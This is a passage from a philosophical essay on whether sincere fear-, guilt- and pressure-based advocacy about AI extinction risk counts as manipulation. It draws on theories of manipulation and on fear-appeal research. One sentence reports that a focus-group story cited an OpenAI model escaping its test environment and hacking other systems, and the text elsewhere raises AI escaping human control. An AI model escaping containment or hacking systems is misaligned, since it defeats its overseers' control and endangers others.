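3. Emotional advocacy moves people by arousing their emotions.
4. So emotional advocacy is manipulative.

The cigarette packets already count against premise 1, and premise 2 is also doubtful, because fear responds to reasons in a way that hiccups don't. We ask people why they are afraid, and we find some of their answers better than others. A woman frightened by what looks like a snake in the grass usually stops being frightened when she sees that it is a hose. If her fear continues, we call it irrational. Nobody asks a man to justify his hiccups or calls them irrational, and they don't stop when he learns something new.

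Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, similarly holds that people respond to their reasons for acting largely through their reasons for believing and feeling things. When a situation calls for a certain emotion, someone who doesn't feel it may fail to do what she has reason to do.

Emotions can also help people recognise reasons. Gorin says that in some cases an emotion makes this recognition possible and then functions as part of the person's rational capacities. A smoker may have known the statistics on lung cancer for twenty years without feeling that they applied to him. Then he sees a photograph of a diseased lung and takes them seriously for the first time. The photograph has given him no new information, but he is thinking better than before. Ana could say the same about her speech. Many of her listeners have read that experts are worried about AI but have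 never felt that this had much to do with their own lives.

Gorin contrasts this with making a woman sad because she tends to behave sensibly when she is sad. The sadness may improve her behaviour, but it doesn't help her see any reason to behave sensibly.

So premise 2 is too sweeping. A critic can replace it with the claim that *some* emotional appeals interfere with reasoning, which is surely true. Gorin describes officials who want a law that will increase their power and enrich their patrons. They spread frightening statements through obedient news media and present the law as a security measure. By then the public is too anxious to examine the law properly, and it passes with little opposition.

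If emotional appeals can be rational, we still have to decide which ones are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is very close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer. If we say that the emotion has to fit the situation, we face the same dispute the trickery theorists have about who decides what fits.

Gorin's contrast suggests a test, which is to ask what the fear depends on. Suppose one of Ana's listeners learns the next morning that her argument has a serious flaw. If he stops being afraid and wishes he hadn't signed, his fear depended on the reason she gave him. If a low sound had made him uneasy instead, learning about the flaw wouldn't make him less uneasy. The test is only partial, because Cleo's audience might also stop being afraid if they learned that armed robots were unlikely. Their fear depends on a reason, but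 Cleo herself thinks that reason is mistaken.

The test can also give different results for different parts of a speech. Ana's description may help people appreciate how bad a catastrophe would be, much as the Golden Rule helps a child appreciate what it is like to be hit, but it doesn't show them how likely one is. If they leave thinking that catastrophe is more probable just because they can now picture it, the description has improved their deliberation about severity but damaged their deliberation about probability. Experiments are needed to find out how often vivid warnings have this effect.

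### Influence that makes deliberation worse

Several philosophers therefore define manipulation by the harm it does to reasoning, and have given up the idea that it bypasses reasoning. Hanna's definition requires the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". This excludes harmless cases such as the photograph of the lung, which is a non-rational means but improves the smoker's deliberation. The officials who frighten the public into accepting a bad law still count as manipulators, because they leave people less able to judge the law.

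The verdict on Ana depends largely on what "worse" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective and procedural ones, and that we can't properly assess these accounts until we know which is meant. Suppose AI poses no danger, and a listener signs after thinking carefully about everything Ana said. He had no objective reason to sign, but there was nothing wrong with how he decided. Now suppose the danger is real, and another listener is too frightened to take in any of the questions afterwards. He has good reason to sign, but he has deliberated badly. Hanna's objective standard makes the verdict on Ana depend on whether she is right about AI, while a procedural standard doesn't, since we could find out, without knowing how dangerous AI is, whether her listeners still weigh objections.

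We also need to decide what to compare their deliberation with. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. An ideally rational listener wouldn't need a description of his own death to take a 10 per cent risk of it seriously, so Ana's speech could only distract him. But her actual listeners may hardly have thought about the subject before they came. A speech that gets them to think about it, even in some alarm, may well improve their deliberation.

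Gorin objects to views of this kind on different grounds, arguing that people can manipulate others without making their deliberation any worse. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time, and until then he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will trust him. In another, a man stands to inherit money from his cousin, who believes that life would be pointless without God. He presents the cousin with the best arguments for atheism he can find. The cousin reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Both victims reasoned well from what they heard, but they could still fairly complain of manipulation.

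Gorin concludes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons, and he contrasts it with honest argument. If someone trying to persuade a friend realises that her argument is unsound, she will normally stop, even if the friend hasn't noticed, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator would carry on, because he cares only whether the argument works.

On this view, good intentions don't stop an act from being manipulative. In one of Gorin's examples, a son wants his mother, who has dementia and an infection, to go to hospital. She won't listen to his reasons, but she sometimes mistakes him for his dead father, whom she would obey. He waits until she makes this mistake, then tells her to go. He wants her to go because she has good reason to. Gorin still calls this paternalistic manipulation, since the son's method has nothing to do with her reasons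 for going and he chose it only because it would work.

Advocates who are certain of their cause are perhaps more likely to commit this kind of manipulation than to commit any other. Ana commits it if she plays the low sound. Cleo comes close to it with her robots, which she chose because people remember them. But Ana's ordinary speech seems not to be manipulative in this way. She preferred a vivid description to a dull one because it would have more effect, but she would drop it if she learned that a catastrophe would be nothing like that, even if her audience never found out. Gorin objects to persuaders who care exclusively, or at least disproportionately, about whether a method works, and Ana also cares whether her description is accurate.

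Gorin allows that it may be permissible to manipulate people who can't respond to reasons, for example to get a very drunk man to hand over a gun he is waving. An advocate might say that the public can't respond to reasons either, but people who come to a public meeting and listen to an argument can. Even if they couldn't, the exception would only excuse the advocate's manipulation, and it would still be manipulation.

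Renzo agrees that manipulation interferes with people's capacity to respond to reasons, but stresses that it works by using that capacity. Hitting someone on the head would also stop her from acting on her reasons, but it wouldn't be manipulation. Tom Sawyer, by contrast, manipulates his friends by pretending to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, which leads them to decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it.

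Renzo also counts it as manipulation to get people to do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as persuading a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy only in order to impress the boss. Cleo does something like this if people sign her petition because they want to stop the robots.

### Intending to interfere

Gorin's and Renzo's accounts make the persuader's state of mind important again. In a later paper (2018), Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Renzo wrote in 2025 that it involves *intentionally* interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. Hanna's definition requires a persuader to use the non-rational means intentionally, but does not require her to intend the damage. So if Ana's speech confuses people when she hoped it would make them think harder, Hanna could still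 call her manipulative, but Gorin and Renzo could not do so on that ground alone.

Renzo illustrates the difference with two versions of a story. In one, Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many innocent people. Al knows this is false, but he dislikes Clint and wants Bianca to attack him. In the other, Al gives her the same evidence because he believes it. He is wrong, but he has been neither unreasonable nor negligent. Bianca can't tell the two situations apart, and in both she is about to attack an innocent man. But only the first Al has manipulated her, while the second has honestly tried to persuade her.

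If Ana is wrong about AI, she is like the second Al. The comparison fits Finn less well, because he *was* negligent. But negligence is not an intention to make people reason badly, so on Renzo's account he doesn't seem to be a manipulator either.

To be cleared in this way, Ana must believe in the danger, believe that fear is the right response to it, and be trying to help her listeners respond to their reasons. Suppose she notices that people stop asking questions after she describes their deaths. This is an unwelcome side effect if she regrets it and gives them time to recover before the discussion. But if she passes the petition round at that moment because nobody is asking questions, she is using their inability to think. She might still believe that their fear is entirely justified and that they all ought to sign. Those beliefs could be enough to clear her on Noggle's account, but they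 shouldn't be enough on Renzo's.

Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulating people into achieving their own goals still fails to treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue those goals. This would answer an advocate who said she was only helping her listeners get what they want, since they want to survive as much as she does. A listener who very much wants to survive may still want to decide for himself whether signing a petition is a sensible way to do so.

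Intentions are no easier for outsiders to check than beliefs. The best evidence is probably how a speaker responds when her audience starts to think, for example whether she answers awkward questions and whether she lets people take a petition home to read. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a speaker who cuts off questions may just be short of time.

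## What experiments show about fear, imagery and deliberation

Fear might stop Ana's listeners from thinking even if she answers every question and lets them take the petition home. Critics who say that fear crowds out deliberation are often making this factual claim. Researchers have run experiments on frightening messages since the 1950s, but most measure whether a message changed people's minds, and few measure how. A listener may sign because fear stopped her from thinking about AI or because it made her think about it for the first time, and a count of signatures can't show which.

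### How far fear persuades

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that received a message depicting a danger with a group that received something less frightening. Most of the messages were about health. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the messages recommended by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was modest and varied a great deal between studies.

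Depicting more fear seems to add little to a message's effect. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate levels of depicted fear, the difference in effect was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The results also don't support the common idea that images overpower an audience in a way that words can't. Text messages had an average effect of 0.36 and messages with pictures or videos 0.20, though the intervals overlap and the two groups of studies used different messages.

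Frightening messages worked better when they also assured people that they could do something effective about the danger (0.43, against 0.21 without the assurance). *Threatening communication*, a stricter re-analysis of six studies that measured behaviour, found that threat had an effect only when people had an effective response available (d = 0.31). The two analyses differ on whether fear works without such a response, but both are weak evidence against the idea that frightened people will accept any remedy, since people who had stopped thinking altogether would presumably not care whether the remedy worked.

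It is hard to infer from results like these how people reasoned. Messages that stressed both the severity of a danger and the reader's personal exposure to it had a clear effect on behaviour, while the effect of those that stressed severity alone could have been zero. For example, one message about breast cancer told women that one in fourteen of them would develop the disease, and a second version gave the same figure and added, "You also run that risk!" The added sentence doesn't change the odds. It may get women to apply the statistic to themselves, as the photograph of a diseased lung did for the smoker, or it may just alarm them, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect.

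Experiments that vary both argument quality and the amount of fear come closer to testing whether fear stops people from thinking. If it does, it should help weak arguments about as much as strong ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues list several such experiments, with conflicting results. In a 2001 experiment by Meijnders and colleagues, fear helped the strong arguments (0.47) and hurt the weak ones (−0.27), which suggests that frightened people were paying attention to quality. In another by the same group, fear helped both equally (0.47 and 0.46). Each of these figures comes from 40 or 54 people, which is too few to rely on.

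Only 71 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis included a measure of how afraid people felt. Researchers mostly used it to check that the messages were frightening, and the messages did raise fear by one standard deviation. The meta-analysis is therefore more about frightening messages than fear itself, and it can't show whether the most frightened people thought least.

### Anxiety and the search for information

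Some political scientists disagree with the critics and think that frightened voters deliberate more than contented ones. This view follows from affective intelligence theory, which Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen set out in 2000 and which holds that people have two emotional systems for dealing with politics. *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning* (Graf, Donath and colleagues, 2024) describes one system as letting people follow their habits, such as voting for their usual party, and the other as detecting threats. According to the theory, when the second system detects a threat, people become anxious, stop relying on habit and start to learn.

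The best-known support comes from Brader (2005), *Striking a Responsive Chord*, which tested whether political advertisements could change how people make choices just by using images and music to arouse emotion. Brader varied the music and pictures but kept the script the same, so the arguments could not explain any difference in viewers' responses. According to the Maclean's article *The science of attack ads*, the frightening versions had ominous music and grainy images of drugs and violence. People who saw them looked for more information and remembered more facts from a newscast shown afterwards. The British Psychological Society adds that the frightening versions made viewers more likely to choose a candidate based on the issues, but did not affect viewers' stated intention to vote.

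Cheerful advertisements, with upbeat music and smiling children, instead made viewers less interested in learning about the candidates and entrenched their existing beliefs. If the same holds for AI, the spokesman who jokes about killer robots may harm his audience's deliberation more than Ana harms hers.

Pooled results are much weaker than this. Graf and colleagues combined 66 publications on emotion and political learning, with more than 100,000 participants. In the 16 experimental datasets on anxiety, its correlation with learning was 0.055, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.146, so the true correlation could easily be zero. A correlation of 0.055 would account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation between people. The correlation for anger was slightly higher, at 0.11, although anxiety has the main role in the theory. Small studies with positive results for anxiety seem to be missing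 from the collection, so the true figure for anxiety may be somewhat higher. Most of the results also concern attention and information seeking, so they are weaker evidence about how much people ended up knowing.

Funck and Lau's *A Meta-Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search* may explain why earlier research was optimistic about anxiety. Anxious people report searching for more information, a weak but reliable link that disappears when researchers observe the search directly. They may feel that they ought to search more, or remember searching more than they did.

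In the same meta-analysis, Funck and Lau also found little reliable sign that emotions make voters rely more on heuristics and less on evidence. Frightened voters should do this if, as the critics claim, fear makes people fall back on crude shortcuts. The average results therefore give little support to the idea that fear improves political thinking or to the idea that it stops it.

### Threatening news

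Frightened people may reason as much as before but from a worse selection of facts. Albertson and Gadarian (2015), in *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, argue that anxious citizens want political information but prefer the threatening kind. In the experiment described in the journal article of the same name, they made people anxious about immigration and then let them search a website containing threatening, reassuring and irrelevant stories. According to LMU Magazine (2017), anxious people were more likely to seek out, remember and agree with the threatening stories.

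Looking for threatening news can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to look for a fire after smelling smoke. The greater readiness to agree is more worrying, because an anxious person should still notice when a frightening story is badly supported. Lühring and colleagues (2024) cite a related result by Martel and colleagues, in which people who focused on emotion rather than reason became worse at telling real political news from false. However, that experiment was about relying on emotion in general, and a person can be afraid without treating her fear as evidence.

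Anxiety also affects whom people trust. In *Don't Worry, Be Trusting?*, Albertson and Gadarian (2015) argue that people cope with political anxiety by turning to those who can inform and protect them. They have studied this in relation to public health, terrorism, climate change and immigration. Anxious people favour those who seem to have relevant expertise. This trust can be sensible, as when people listen to doctors in an epidemic, but *Anxiety in Democratic Life* warns that it can also leave them open to manipulation.

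At the public meeting, Ana both frightens the audience and, as the expert, offers a way to reduce the danger. If these findings carry over, her listeners will trust her more because she has frightened them, then go home and read articles that agree with her. They may never come across a good objection. They can still be thinking throughout, so this would not count as manipulation on the literal bypass account, but someone who defines manipulation as making people deliberate less well has reason to be concerned.

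### Insensitivity to probability

Fear may also make people worse at taking account of how likely an outcome is. Psychologists have long known that people choosing between gambles react strongly when an impossible outcome becomes slightly possible, or when a near-certain outcome becomes certain, but much less to changes in between. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* proposed that this pattern is stronger for outcomes that arouse emotion, so that a small chance of something thrilling or dreadful weighs more than it should, and further changes in its probability matter less.

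Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, supported this by showing that preferences can reverse. People preferred an emotionally dull prize to an exciting one when they were sure to get whichever they chose, but preferred the exciting one when the probability of getting either was low. If people multiplied the value of a prize by its probability, their preference would have stayed the same, since both prizes had become equally unlikely.

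The finding fits the broader theory in *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) that people's feelings about a risk have their own effect on decisions, alongside their estimates of how likely and how bad it is. In an experiment Elliott published in 1975, people's hearts beat as fast before a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock as before a certain one.

This matters for AI because much of the disagreement is about probability. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that human extinction would be dreadful yet give it odds that differ by a factor of thousands. If a vivid description makes listeners insensitive to probability, it makes them insensitive to what the experts dispute.

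The damage is greatest when the probability is low, as an invented example shows. Ana's organisation gives two versions of her talk, one vivid and one dry. Some audiences hear that the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and others that it is 50 per cent. Afterwards everyone says how many years they would wait for useful new AI products in order to avoid the danger:

| Talk | Told 1 per cent | Told 50 per cent | Difference |
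|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 years | 20 years | 18 years |
| Vivid | 16 years | 22 years | 6 years |

At 50 per cent, the vivid talk changes little, because people who have heard the dry one are already willing to wait a long time. At 1 per cent, it multiplies the acceptable delay by eight. An advocate who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain therefore has little to fear from this effect, while Ben, who gives it 10 per cent, should take it more seriously. (A signature would be a poor measure here. Someone might reasonably think that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is enough reason to sign, and she would then sign at either probability without neglecting anything.)

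The evidence for the effect is not strong, however. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a register of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, in the 2018 project Many Labs 2, and classifies it as a failure. Emotionally attractive options were slightly *less* popular when they were uncertain (d = −0.08, with an interval from −0.13 to −0.03), and the interval excludes any effect in the predicted direction. The replication tested attractive outcomes, so people may still respond differently to dreaded ones.

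Experiments with real unpleasant outcomes have produced conflicting results. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between lotteries over actual electric shocks and found that they weighted probabilities much as people in earlier studies had. In *Money does not stink*, participants said how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant smell, then chose between gambles with that smell or with losses of that amount. They were less sensitive to probability when the smell was at stake. Neither a bad smell nor a brief shock is much like the end of humanity, so it would be rash to assume that people respond to extinction as they do to either.

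Vividness may also make severity harder to judge. In a review of research on emotion and rationality, Pham reports that people who use their feelings to judge how much something matters tend to neglect its scale. Ana's description of deaths in the room may help listeners appreciate what dying in a catastrophe would be like, but still leave them unable to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and eight billion.

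### Experiments on AI warnings

Research on warnings about AI itself is recent and mostly concerns persuasion. The experiment closest to Ana's case appears in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read an article about the danger. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might become extremely powerful, but one was frightening, one was hopeful and one mixed the two. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. The hopeful article increased support for regulation most, partly because it convinced readers that regulation could work. Both of these articles also made readers more inclined to look for information and discuss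 the subject.

That last result is only tentative support for affective intelligence theory, because Funck and Lau found that an inclination to look things up does not reliably predict actual searching. The study's author also wrote all three articles and accepts that they differed in more than tone. A higher estimate of risk is an improvement only if the reader's earlier estimate was too low.

Other studies compare topics rather than emotions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public, which worries more about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They suggest that people avoid thoughts of death and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports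 how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages on AI risk in July and August 2026. One story in support of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Both projects are useful to campaigners who want to be heard, but people don't necessarily understand a message better because they like it more.

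*The As-If Machine* (2026) is the clearest test of narrative, although participants wrote their stories with an AI system and the study didn't ask about AI catastrophe. The stories described the participants' own lives after a policy decision. Compared with reading an ordinary vignette, writing a story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two subjects tested, science funding and satellite cybersecurity. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90. Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 relative to the vignette for satellite cybersecurity, but by only 0.16 for science funding, which suggests that people can feel much closer to a danger without changing their minds much about what to do.

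A survey at a real event gives some idea of how an audience like Ana's responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard evening at which Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then took 35 minutes of questions and counterarguments from a moderator and another 13 minutes of questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average. The ten who called themselves experts mostly kept the same estimate, and two lowered theirs.

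Confidence also rose, especially among newcomers. The paper takes this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity, but people swayed by emotion also become more confident, so the rise doesn't favour either explanation. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answers they thought were expected. The event also combined a talk, a debate and questions, so we can't tell how much of the change came from arguments and how much from feelings.

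The Harvard survey did not test whether people understood the arguments better afterwards, or whether their confidence matched the evidence they had. The main results of the other AI studies concern perceived risk, closeness, favourable reactions and support for policies. None of these studies separates the image from the argument and then checks what people know, so they don't settle whether a vivid warning makes a catastrophe seem more probable just because people can picture it.

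Such a check would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask people to explain how AI might escape human control, to state the best objection they had heard, and to say how far expert estimates differ. The first question would show that Cleo's audience had misunderstood, because they would describe robots. The second would show whether frightened listeners had taken in the discussion. Calibration is harder to check because researchers cannot observe extinction repeatedly, but they could at least test whether people become less confident when they learn that experts disagree.

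### Ana and her audience

On average, fear has no clear effect on how much political information people look up or on whether they rely on shortcuts, so a bypass theorist can't use these experiments to dismiss Ana's speech as an assault on reason. The theorist can still object more narrowly that frightened listeners tend to pick out threatening facts, agree with them too easily and trust whoever offers protection. A more tentative objection is that they may lose track of how likely the danger is.

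Ana could reduce these risks without making her speech duller. She could repeat the probability after the frightening part, recommend a good sceptical article, and ask her listeners what would change their minds. If they can answer, their fear still depends on reasons. Her organisation could also run the experiment with the dry and vivid talks in a few evenings.

An average effect doesn't show how fear affected any particular person. A null result could mean that fear affects nobody's thinking, or that it sharpens some people's and paralyses others'. A listener who froze when Ana described his death has a complaint, even if her description led the man beside him to read further. The experiments also compare frightening messages with milder ones or with none, so they can't settle which comparison is right for Ana.

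Experimenters cannot determine whether people who ignore reassuring articles about AI are biased or are giving those articles about the attention they deserve, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. They can measure more neutral things, such as whether people remember an objection or respond to a change in the odds. Someone who thinks manipulation works by bypassing reason, and who wants evidence that fear makes deliberation worse, should define "worse" in those terms.

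Even a large and repeatable loss of reasoning in her audience would by itself count against Ana only on accounts like Hanna's, which don't require her to intend the damage. The other accounts depend on what she was trying to do, which a survey of her audience can't show. But the results can change what she knows. Suppose Ana runs the experiment and finds that people who hear the vivid talk can no longer distinguish a 1 per cent danger from a 50 per cent one. If she gives the same talk the following week because it brings in more signatures, the confusion, which had been accidental, becomes part of her method.

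## Guilt, urgency and messages chosen because they work

Eva's listeners could meet every standard for careful deliberation and still sign the petition for a poor reason. They might remember the objections, know the odds and think the petition is a mistake, but sign because their neighbours will hear who refused. Eva has said nothing she disbelieves, and everyone can see what she wants. If she also thinks that people who hesitate deserve to feel ashamed, an account of manipulation as trickery gives little reason to call her manipulative.

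Dan believes in the danger too. He isn't trying to lead anyone astray, because the only effect of his messages he considers is whether people sign.

On pressure accounts, which cover people like Eva, non-coercive pressure such as guilt or the threat of disapproval is enough to make influence manipulative. On carelessness accounts, which cover people like Dan, a persuader manipulates if she chooses her method without caring whether it shows the audience their reasons. Anyone who accepts either kind of account must reject premise 1 of the sincerity defence, since neither requires the persuader to aim at anything she thinks mistaken.

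### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in a 1986 book on informed consent. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a doctor wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug and makes it clear that they would be upset if he refused. The patient isn't forced to take the drug or convinced that it is his best course, but he takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, since the doctor has made it "awkward and difficult to resist".

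The doctor may be completely sincere, and is even right about the drug. If the doctor nevertheless manipulates the patient, premise 1 is false.

Eva does much the same thing to a roomful of people. On this account, she manipulates anyone who signs because refusing would be awkward. But the account may also imply that people who have done very little are manipulative. Suppose Ana looks crestfallen when a friend walks past the table without signing, and he turns back to cheer her up. He has felt some pressure, but it would be harsh to say that she manipulated him.

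Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's 1992 account of manipulation offers a way to separate the two. They argue that influence becomes manipulative when the persuader no longer mainly intends to convince the other person, in good faith, that the action makes sense by that person's own rational assessment. Instead, the persuader tries to "engineer the needed assent" by putting calculated pressure on whatever in the other person's motivation seems easiest to exploit. While Ana's disappointment isn't calculated, Eva calculates her announcement about the neighbours and makes it to people she has already failed to convince.

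Kligman and Culver distinguish this from coercion, which no rational person could be expected to resist. Most people can withstand a few cold looks from the neighbours, so Eva probably doesn't coerce anyone, though she might come close in a village where everyone depends on everyone else.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 account is narrower. He first defined manipulation as influence through deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness, but then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the persuader directs it at a weakness she thinks will leave the other person unable to resist. Wanting the neighbours' good opinion is hardly a weakness, so Eva's general announcement may not be manipulative. But if she notices that a shy young man can't bear to be stared at, and asks him in front of the whole room why he hasn't signed, Rudinow would say she is manipulating him. Her belief that he has this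 weakness matters, even if it is mistaken, but her beliefs about AI make no difference.

In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) argues against a single scale of pressure on which rational persuasion exerts none, manipulation a moderate amount and coercion the most. A gang member who wants your shoes threatens to beat you up, and a bored millionaire offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the million harder to resist, but only the gang member is coercing you. Similarly, a teenager may care more about a girl's promise to think he is "really cool" than about the state's threat to arrest him. So we can't judge Eva only by how badly her listeners wanted to leave. We also have to consider what kind of pressure she used.

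### Deserved guilt and the price of refusing

When Eva asks people what they will tell their children, she appeals to guilt, and guilt can be a response to reasons. Suppose a father agrees that the danger is serious and that the petition would help, but can't be bothered to walk over to the table. He has some cause to feel guilty, and Eva's question may make him realize it. The same question is unfair to a father who doubts her argument. He disagrees with Eva about what would be good for his children but isn't neglecting them, and she can make him feel guilty only by treating his disagreement as indifference.

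She may do this sincerely. If she thinks all hesitation is shameful, she wants her listeners to feel what she considers fitting, so on Noggle's trickery account she isn't manipulating them. A story of Barnhill's, which Klenk quotes, suggests that the account is too lenient. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He thinks she *ought* to feel extremely guilty, whereas in Barnhill's earlier story about Brazil he was really worried about the expense and thought the guilt excessive. Janice cancels the New York trip. Barnhill and Klenk both regard his behavior as manipulation.

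It matters a lot that Mike keeps repeating himself. The first time, he tells Janice something true about the burden her holiday will put on other people, which a considerate daughter might want to know. By the tenth time she already knows it, so hearing it again gives her no further reason to stay at home and only makes the weekend more unpleasant. Similarly, Eva could ask her question once from the stage and let people think about it, or she could stand at the door and ask everyone who leaves without signing.

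Eva's warning about the neighbours is harder to defend, because it would work just as well on someone who was right to refuse. A listener who had studied the subject for years and correctly concluded that the petition would do harm would get the same cold looks as one who hadn't paid attention. The warning gives both of them a reason to sign that has nothing to do with AI. Eva may think people who refuse deserve their neighbours' disapproval, but then she is punishing them for their answer rather than helping them reach one. The signatures also mislead whoever receives the petition, who will assume that the people who signed want the training stopped, when some only wanted to be left alone.

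Similar words can be harmless from someone else. A friend might whisper, as useful information, that people in this town will talk if you don't sign. Cohen makes the same point about the sentence "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!", which can be rational persuasion, manipulation or coercion depending on the couple. Eva, however, is both predicting what the neighbours will hear and planning to make sure they hear it.

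Eva might also use shame only because it works, while thinking that people who want a week to consider have nothing to be ashamed of. She would then be manipulating them even on Noggle's trickery account, without any need for a pressure account, because she would be producing an emotion that she thinks is unfitting.

### Real and invented deadlines

Urgency can put pressure on people too. Suppose a parliamentary committee will meet on Thursday and accept signatures until Wednesday night. If Eva tells her audience this, she gives them a good reason to decide by Wednesday. If she has invented the committee, she is lying, and a trickery account is enough to explain what is wrong with that.

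A deadline can also be true but artificial. Eva announces that she will put the petition away at nine o'clock, and she does. She set the deadline to stop people from reflecting, because those who go home and read about the subject tend not to come back. Her listeners believe nothing false about the deadline, though they may assume she has a practical reason for it. On Kligman and Culver's account this is manipulation, because she has given up trying to convince people and is using time pressure to get their assent. It is also manipulation on Rudinow's account if she thinks her listeners can't resist being rushed.

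A sincere belief that catastrophe is near doesn't justify rushing someone who has time to decide. Ana might think that AI systems could escape human control within three years, and also that her neighbour should take a week to decide whether to sign a petition. His decision is less urgent than the danger, or not urgent at all, but an advocate can easily speak of both with the same urgency without noticing. If somebody asks Ana whether he can sign tomorrow, and he can, she should say so.

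Hurrying people can also be kind. Cohen imagines a friend who is wavering between two options only because she finds it hard to make final decisions. One is clearly better by her own standards and she is bound to choose it eventually, but by then it may be gone. So you rush and pester her until she shouts that she'll take it. Cohen regards this as manipulation by pressure, even though you did it for her sake and she chose what was best for her. Cohen means the example as a problem for Noggle's theory of why pressure is manipulative.

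### Pressure as a way of causing mistakes

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulation is always an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, which is why things as different as trickery and pressure can both count. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Manipulative pressure works only if its target acts akratically, meaning that he acts against his own judgement of what is best out of weakness of will. Noggle defends this idea, which he calls the Mistake Account, at length in his 2025 book *Manipulation*.

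Some made-up numbers illustrate how pressure can produce such a mistake. A listener believes the petition is wrong, and signing it would trouble his conscience by 5 points. Eva's disapproval would trouble him by only 1, since he will have forgotten it by breakfast, so he ought to refuse. But while she is looking at him, her disapproval feels like 8. He signs, and at breakfast he is annoyed with himself. Eva's pressure didn't give him enough reason to sign, and it worked only because he overreacted to it.

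Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement, so someone can do the right thing out of weakness if that judgement is wrong. Eva therefore can't defend herself by saying that signing was the right thing to do and he made no mistake. If she knows that he still disagrees with her and is giving in to escape her stare, she is relying on his weakness, however good she thinks the result is.

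The account treats the lazy father differently, which is a point in its favour. He already thinks he should sign, so his failure to get up is weakness of will. If Eva's question shames him into getting up, she has helped him avoid a mistake.

Cohen objects that people can give in to manipulative pressure without making any mistake. Two parents are discussing whether to take the family camping. The one who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen thinks this parent was clearly manipulated, although nobody tricked anyone.

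Suppose a shopkeeper in Eva's audience is in the same position. He thinks the petition is wrong, which again counts 5 points against signing, but half his customers are in the room, and being known as the man who refused would lose him 9 points. He signs, and in his situation he is right to. The Mistake Account seems to imply that Eva's pressure on him was not manipulative, although her pressure on the man who overreacted to a frown was. This is backwards, because the shopkeeper has more to complain about.

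Noggle could answer that Eva coerced the shopkeeper, or that she manipulated his situation rather than his mind, as a party does when it redraws electoral districts. Cohen himself calls the camping trip "indirect" manipulation because the parent changed the circumstances. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this distinction is hard to apply to emotional blackmail. A man who threatens to end a friendship removes the option of refusing him and keeping the friendship, but he also seems to interfere with his friend's psychology about as directly as a deceiver would. Eva's threat likewise removes an option and seems to act directly on the shopkeeper's mind.

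More generally, Cohen doubts that people are always mistaken when a group influences them more than their own assessment of the argument. Social life requires people to give way to one another to some extent, partly because others may have noticed something they can't explain at the moment. A man who signs because a dozen sensible neighbours have signed may be trusting them wisely, even if he couldn't defend their reasons.

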